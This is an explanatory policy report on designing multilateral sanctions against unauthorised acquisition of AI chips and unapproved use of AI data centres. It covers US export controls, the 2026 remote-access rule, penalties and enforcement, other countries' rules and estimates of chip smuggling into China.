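# Multilateral sanctions for unauthorised acquisition of AI chips or use of AI facilities: design and effectiveness

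## What would be punished, and what is a sanction?

Multilateral sanctions for AI hardware would be penalties that a group of governments agrees to impose on anyone who obtains restricted AI chips without permission or runs a computing facility in breach of the group's rules. No such regime exists as of December 2026. Individual governments, above all the United States, restrict AI chip exports under their own laws, and researchers have drafted treaties that no state has adopted. The nearest thing to a joint commitment is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, in which the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that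 the declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions.

### The hardware and its makers

An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous volume of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single chip is of little use for developing the most capable models, known as frontier models, so developers link thousands of chips in a data centre and run them together for weeks. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, so ten thousand of them cost about $340 million, excluding the building and electricity. Anyone who breaks the rules at this scale is therefore likely to have a lot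 of money or the backing of a state.

Governments that want to control AI tend to focus on chips because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that hardware differs in four ways: large clusters are conspicuous, suppliers can physically withhold chips, inspectors can measure computing power, and very few firms make chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* relies on much the same properties, but also warns that a developer who cannot get chips at home can rent them in another jurisdiction, which matters for sanctions.

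Few companies make advanced AI chips because the work is so difficult. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips but send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to be made. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and the UN board puts its share of the most advanced ones at about 90%. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon and are built only by ASML in the Netherlands. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive and comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no alternative to TSMC for this packaging at comparable scale.

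A coalition that included the home states of five firms could, in theory, stop most of the world's new supply of AI chips. The home states of the three memory makers have signed the San Francisco Declaration, but Taiwan and the Netherlands have not.

Huawei is already a partial exception to this concentration. It builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, which it developed after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. That share is small, but backfilling could begin this way, with a supplier outside a coalition selling what the coalition withholds.

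### How to measure computing power

Rules about chips need numbers in them, and three units come up constantly.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a stock of mixed chips as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ, but it is good enough to show how fast AI data centres are growing. By Epoch AI's count, the largest held about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026.

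US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, gives an example in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so without the multiplication a chip's rating would depend on which number format its maker chose to advertise. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a data-centre chip in the Bureau's most tightly controlled category. *Largest AI Data Center*, a note on estimating the capacity of such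 sites, puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. An H100 running at its theoretical peak performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. At that rate, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip about 270 years, or a thousand chips 100 days, and it would take longer in practice because no chip sustains its peak. This is the most obvious reason frontier developers need so many chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute so far came from using more chips, and the rest from better chips and longer runs.

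A limit in TPP or H100e restricts what somebody has, or has access to. A limit in FLOP restricts what they do with it.

### Two offences

Unauthorised acquisition means obtaining controlled chips without the required licence or approval, including by theft. The typical method is diversion, in which goods sold lawfully for one destination or user end up with a forbidden one. A trading company might order servers, name itself as the final user, and ship them on to a buyer who could not have got a licence.

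Unapproved facility use means running a data centre for a customer or purpose, or at a scale, that the rules forbid or that the operator failed to declare as required. It can occur even when every chip was acquired legally. The most common worry is remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. For years the Bureau advised that export controls did not cover the sale of computing power because the seller shipped nothing.

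A US rule of November 2026 changed that. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a site can also come under the rule long after its chips were delivered, if the operator takes on a new customer.

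The type of offence affects what a sanction could achieve. Acquisition involves physical objects, so it tends to leave evidence such as invoices, customs entries and serial numbers. But once the chips have arrived, the harm is hard to reverse without seizing them. Misuse of a facility can begin or end within hours, and most of the evidence is in records that the operator controls, but an operator under pressure can stop the misuse.

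Some cases are hard to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide compliance with an AI agreement into keeping new chips inside a monitored system, keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, and finding capacity that is already hidden. Hidden capacity may involve no unlawful purchase, since a firm could have bought its chips before any agreement existed, and its only offence would be failing to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden capacity to be the first of the three to fail as dangerous work comes to need fewer chips, because a small facility looks much like any other building.

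### Who might be at fault

Very different actors can commit either offence, or help somebody else to.

| Actor | Unauthorised acquisition | Unapproved facility use |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Names a false end user and ships the chips on | Supplies a data centre while knowing of its forbidden customer |
| Cloud company | Buys chips through a front company | Rents capacity to a forbidden customer, or never checks who owns the customer |
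| Host state that looks away | Tolerates smuggling through its ports | Does not inspect data centres on its soil, or ignores what inspectors find |
| Party that cheats on an agreement | Imports or makes chips outside the agreed count | Runs an undeclared site or a forbidden training run |
| Non-party that never accepted the rule | Buys from smugglers or from suppliers outside the coalition | Uses its own data centres as it likes |

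A single shipment can involve several possible targets for sanctions. For example, a trader might sell servers to a cloud company that rents them to a blacklisted laboratory, while the local government collects tax and makes no inquiries. Punishing the trader is easiest, but probably achieves the least if another trader can take its place.

The actors also differ in whether they broke an obligation, and to whom. A trader who lies on a licence form has broken a law, while a party that hides a data centre has broken a promise to other states. The case of a host state that tolerates evasion is less clear, because governments generally have no duty to enforce another country's export rules. A coalition that punishes the host state is therefore making a political choice about how much tolerance of evasion it will accept. The US government has signalled that it may make that choice alone. The Vanguard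 USA reports that, under the November rule, the Commerce Department could respond to such tolerance with measures such as import restrictions.

A non-party has not legally violated the agreement, though the coalition calls it a "violator". The coalition has leverage over the non-party because it controls goods the non-party wants.

### Denial, penalty and sanction

People often use "sanction" for any restriction on trade in chips. Three separate instruments are involved.

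An export control requires the exporter to get a licence before shipping, and the government can refuse even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, officials began to weigh case by case whether US exporters could send China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. Faster chips still faced a presumption of denial. The conditions for case-by-case review covered matters such as American supply, independent testing and the buyer's security procedures, and did not require China to make amends for anything.

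A legal penalty is a fine or prison term imposed under one country's law after a prosecutor or agency shows that a particular person broke a particular rule. It works only where the authorities can reach the person or their assets, so a smuggler who stays abroad may escape it.

A sanction is a burden or restriction that governments impose on a state, firm or person in response to forbidden conduct, usually without a trial. Researchers call the state or coalition that imposes it the sender, and whoever it falls on the target. A government can freeze the target's assets, ban imports from it, bar it from domestic banks, or cut off its future supply of chips. Sanctions are multilateral when several senders act on a common decision.

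A secondary sanction penalises a third party for dealing with the target. Suppose a coalition has sanctioned a laboratory for buying smuggled chips. If a bank in a neutral country finances the laboratory's next purchase, the coalition can bar the bank from its financial markets, even if the bank has broken no law where it operates. Most banks would give up one laboratory as a customer to keep access to the dollar. Secondary sanctions therefore extend a coalition's reach well beyond its members, which is also why neutral governments resent them.

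In practice, export controls and sanctions overlap. The US Entity List names foreign firms and organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. The list is formally an export control, but it functions as a sanction when officials add a firm for helping smugglers.

### What a sanction is for

Scholars of sanctions commonly distinguish three aims: coercing the target into changing its conduct, constraining what it can do, whatever it decides, and signalling to everyone else that the rule stands and that breaking it has consequences. A measure can fail at one aim and succeed at another, so whether sanctions "work" can be judged only against a specific aim.

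Suppose a state loses its supply of new chips because it runs an undeclared data centre, and it still refuses to close the site. The sanction has failed to coerce the state, but it seems to have succeeded in constraining it, because the site cannot grow. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a facility that equalled the record when supplies stopped would have less than a third of the record capacity a year later, and less than a tenth after two years.

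Whether freezing a site at its current number of chips is a constraint depends on what the coalition fears. If it fears that the target will overtake its rivals, the freeze is a constraint because it makes the target fall behind. If it fears a fixed level of danger, such as a model that anyone can train with 100,000 chips, a frozen site with that many chips can still train the model, and better algorithms will let it do more each year. Backfilling would weaken the constraint in both cases.

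A sanction's success as a signal depends more on how other states interpret it than on how much it harms the target. A coalition that punishes a minor trader but excuses a large ally shows other governments that the rule is negotiable, even if the sanction bankrupts the trader.

The aims can also work against each other. Coercion needs a believable promise that the sanction will end once the target complies. A sender that mainly wants to hold a rival back has little reason to keep that promise, and the rival will see little point in complying if it expects to be denied chips anyway. Export controls make coercion harder still, because a state that already cannot buy the best chips has less to lose when a coalition threatens to withhold them.

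## Which rules on AI chips and data centres exist today, and how are breaches punished?

Almost all current penalties for diverting AI chips come from national law, most of it American. The United States claims jurisdiction over goods made with US design software or manufacturing tools, wherever those goods end up, and nearly all advanced chips depend on such software or tools. A trader in one Asian country who sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a buyer in another can therefore break US law without dealing with anyone in the United States.

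### From October 2022 to the H200 exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and to the equipment for making them, in October 2022. Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market that fell just within the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau reinforced the rules, and licence requirements began to depend on where the buyer has its headquarters as well as where the chips are going. The Bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

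The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

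In January 2026 the Bureau loosened the controls on China. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip needs a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second as well as a TPP below 21,000, limits that admit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Bureau attached some unusual conditions:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
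- An American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample from each shipment, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.
- The applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and the buyer must screen its customers.

The exception covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial, so on paper a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Johor.

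Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, accounted for 225,000 of them. If most of the approved chips were H200s, which have about the same TPP as H100s, their combined computing capacity would exceed that of the world's largest AI data centre at the time. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 sales to China.

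A sale that US officials would almost certainly have refused in December 2025 could be lawful a month later. This makes joint sanctions harder to design, because a coalition can't punish unauthorised acquisition consistently if its leading member keeps changing what it authorises.

### How the remote-access rule works

The most important rule for data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November 2026. It rarely refers to AI because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in US government documents, but the hardware is the same.

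Suppose a data centre in Portugal orders Nvidia servers and plans to rent them to a Chinese AI company. The supplier needs a US licence if it knows of the plan and the capacity is above the threshold. The rule applies to customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore a restricted customer even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

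The rule also applies when a Chinese company uses a middleman. It covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If a Portuguese start-up with one Chinese client rents enough computing power, its cloud provider could fall under the rule.

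A licence is required when restricted customers get access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $26 million at their release price.

This limit is low by industry standards. The largest AI data centre has about a thousand times as much capacity, and WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But the limit applies to capacity at any one time and does not restrict how long a customer may use it. At their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would complete a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 130 days. In practice, the run would take perhaps two or three times as long, which a patient customer might accept.

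Data centres count together towards the threshold when they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting chips between such sites. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether an operator must also add up what it rents to separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese firms renting 400 H100s each would exceed the limit only if their rentals were combined. A single firm might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but quite well for running existing models.

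Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that export law has long defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule also requires a supplier to ask the data centre how it screens customers and whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption discourages suppliers from avoiding these questions, as they would have reason to do under a simpler rule.

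**Change of use.** If the Portuguese operator buys its servers for local customers and rents them to a Chinese company two years later, the Bureau treats the switch as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the servers have not moved. Whoever possesses the hardware then needs a licence, including an operator that played no part in the original export. Data centres owned by American companies are not exempt. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

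Data centres that already served restricted customers on a "significant" scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, and applying within that time is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as 17 February 2027. The Bureau did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that anything above 12 million TPP probably counts.

One exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and the supplier must report the arrangement.

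### Is the rule legally secure?

The rule's weakest point may be the Bureau's authority to write it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau regulate exports and transfers of items. Renting out computing power is a service, which is why the Bureau long did not regulate it. WilmerHale point out that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, on the apparent premise that it needed new powers to regulate such rentals. Congress has not enacted the bill. An operator facing a penalty could therefore argue that a chip that stays in the same rack, under the same owner, has not been transferred.

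An older control applies to exports "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau now maintains that this control always covered data centres where such an entity remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies in violation to disclose their own breaches. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. If the Bureau is right, some operators broke the law years ago while following what they took to be official advice.

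### Pressure on the countries in between

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, officials reviewing an application consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. A government that helps to catch smugglers can thus expect its companies to get chips more easily.

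The United Arab Emirates gets more favourable terms. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the Commerce Department cleared the way in July 2026 for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. Under the November rule, other Emirati buyers need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for transactions that do need one.

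In the preamble, the Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. Apart from the import restrictions mentioned in the previous section, they could face new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system, and the Bureau could blacklist the people involved or temporarily cut them off. This is the nearest thing in current law to a sanction on a host state. But the Bureau has promised only to "consider" these measures and has published no test for what counts as tolerating evasion.

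### What violators face

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully violates the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Bureau can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that illegally shipped ten thousand H100s for $340 million could therefore owe $680 million in civil penalties.

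The Bureau can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from dealing in goods covered by US export rules and bars others from supplying them with those goods. For a data-centre operator that needs new chips every year, this could be worse than a fine. It also works against a foreign company with no assets in the United States, as long as suppliers obey it.

The Entity List works in much the same way but requires no finding that anyone broke the law. Officials from several departments can add a foreign company if they consider it a risk to national security or foreign policy. They have become very reluctant to grant exceptions. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 142 additions in the 2025 fiscal year, and only 16 new licences for listed companies in its last three quarters. Listing can be slow. The investigation of Megaspeed,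 a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, began in 2024, but the company was not listed until November 2026. In November 2025, the Bureau also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the list to affiliates of listed companies.

Companies' combined civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and investigations led to 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year. A few large cases explain much of the increase in penalties. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, paid a $95 million civil penalty for exports to blacklisted parties in China, which was 88% of all the civil penalties the Bureau imposed that fiscal year. The 2026 fiscal year looks similar. The Bureau's civil penalties came to about $258 million in the first six and a half months, and Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A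 New Era* describes a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over the alleged illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment.

Neither case involved AI chips, and both companies are American, with reputations to protect and assets the government can reach. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how the same penalties would work against a trading company that exists for six months and keeps its money abroad.

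### Who enforces the rules

The Bureau has worldwide responsibilities but fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. The Commerce Department acknowledged temporarily assigning some agents to guard the commerce secretary. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left the department in 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and export enforcement.

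The Bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped. They covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals, in 73 countries. Officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives the number of export control officers abroad as 25, which would mean about 65 checks per officer per year. Even a thorough check proves only where the chips were at the time, because a server can leave a warehouse the day after an inspection.

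Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked for:

| | Before | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Export control officers abroad | 25 | More than 65 |
| Special agents | Fewer than 200 | 290 more |

The request for the whole Bureau was $450 million. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, so there is support for much of the increase. But new agents take time to hire and train, and the remote-access rule has already created a new type of offence for the Bureau to investigate.

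Besides money, disagreement within the government may constrain enforcement. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the remote-access rule, credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the government was split over issuing the rule. The Bureau must now enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote, and it has considerable discretion over licences.

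### Bills in Congress

Two bills would fill gaps in these powers. One, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported AI chips, or to monitor inventories, so that it can detect diversion. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this year's, and the act is not law.

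The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examines this version and objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. This is a fair point, but the department could address it by making the visits unannounced.

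The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House but not the Senate. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled hardware when that access could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That would remove most of the doubt about the November rule. The defence bill may achieve the same result, since it is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

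Under a third measure in the package, the Match Act, US officials would first negotiate with key allied governments over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would then have to impose American controls on foreign manufacturers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) says the aim is to require allies to stop those sales. If the act becomes law, allied cooperation will depend partly on the threat of American penalties.

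### What other governments do

Several countries in the chip supply chain have their own binding rules. These cover different goods, mostly those that each country makes or handles.

| Government | Main rule | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Since June 2025, exporters have needed permits to send controlled goods to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer | Prison or fines |
| Japan | Since July 2023, exporters have needed licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Prison or fines |
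| Netherlands | ASML needs licences to export its advanced lithography machines | Prison or fines |
| Malaysia | Since July 2025, companies have needed permits to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, with 30 days' notice | Prison or fines |
| European Union | A common list of goods with civilian and military uses requires export licences | Each member state sets its own |
| Singapore | General export control and customs law, with no equivalent of the US chip rules | Prison or fines |

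The Japanese and Dutch rules restrict chipmaking tools and do little about finished chips. Taiwan's permits matter more for acquisition, because TSMC is based there, but they cover particular Chinese companies and would not stop a shipment to an unknown trader in a third country. None of these governments has a rule comparable to the American one on renting out computing power. Malaysia may be moving towards one. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Disclosure would at least show the authorities which sites to ask about.

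A government can punish smuggling without enforcing American law, as Singapore has shown. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison. The government has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. Because the case rests on the alleged lie, Singapore might have had nothing to prosecute if the buyer had told the truth and the supplier had shipped anyway.

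### Declarations without penalties

Joint commitments are much weaker than these national laws. The San Francisco Declaration comes from Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries concerned with the supply chain for chips and AI. A signatory that did nothing about smuggling would face no agreed penalty, only embarrassment and perhaps some US pressure.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from the same month, is mainly about how developers test their models, not chip smuggling. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories committed to outside testing where appropriate and to warning one another about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines, shared limits on risk or penalties.

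Later in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Secretary-General cannot impose such a framework, so states would have to negotiate any obligations and any penalties for breaching them.

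## How much restricted hardware gets through, and would larger penalties stop it?

Smugglers probably brought several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, and about a third of China's. It is close to the capacity of the largest AI data centre in May 2026, though the smuggled chips went to many buyers.

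### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI separately modelled how many leave the lawful supply chain (diversion) and how many reach users in China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two models should give roughly the same total.

The diversion model starts from indictments and investigative journalism, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or went to China. Epoch AI first reduces this figure, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. It then scales the result up to account for smuggling that nobody noticed. To do this it assumes a detection rate, meaning the share of diverted computing power that has come to light, with a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10 to 80%. (A footnote gives 10 to 60%.)

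The assumed share of all smuggling that the alleged diversion represents affects the estimate more than any other assumption. Suppose that 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversion reached China. The total smuggled would be 600,000 if that was 25% of all smuggling, 1.5 million if it was 10%, and less than 190,000 if it was 80%. Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, slightly wider than the range in this example.

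The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had found 70 to 100 sellers, but spoke to only a minority of them. The model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

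The headline figure is a weighted average of the two models' estimates, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the models' errors are unrelated. But the models use some of the same cases, so the published interval may be too narrow.

The evidence also comes mostly from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up nearly 90% of the computing power in the diversion allegations. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the total would fall by more than a third. To allow for this, Epoch AI uses zero as its lower bound for the number of chips Megaspeed diverted.

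### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also published estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), as did ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

| Source | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 770,000 |
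| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for its resale model. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

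A single piece of news can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about a million H100e in data centres abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggling. Epoch AI excludes this capacity from its total because US rules generally allowed such rentals at the time. Stopping all smuggling would therefore not have affected China's largest foreign source of computing power, at least until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

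### Trade and procurement records

In September 2026 Epoch AI found a discrepancy in customs data, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro allegations, it would represent about 180,000 H100e.

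This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on prosecutors' claims or dealers' stories. But customs totals don't show which chips were in the servers, and two countries can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. The gap also doesn't cover chips that travelled through other countries.

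C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It identified specific transactions, but not many of them:

- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.
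- Fifty shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

These findings show that restricted chips reached identifiable buyers by several routes, but they give almost no indication of the total. The chips they cover come to about $15 million, less than 1% of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says its figures almost certainly understate the flow.

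### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most of the money involved is in cases that no court has decided.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that many of these went on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025 (The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). The indictment does not name the buyer, but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company.

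One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court has moved his trial to March 2027. The third defendant is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea establishes his own part in a conspiracy but does not prove the other two guilty.

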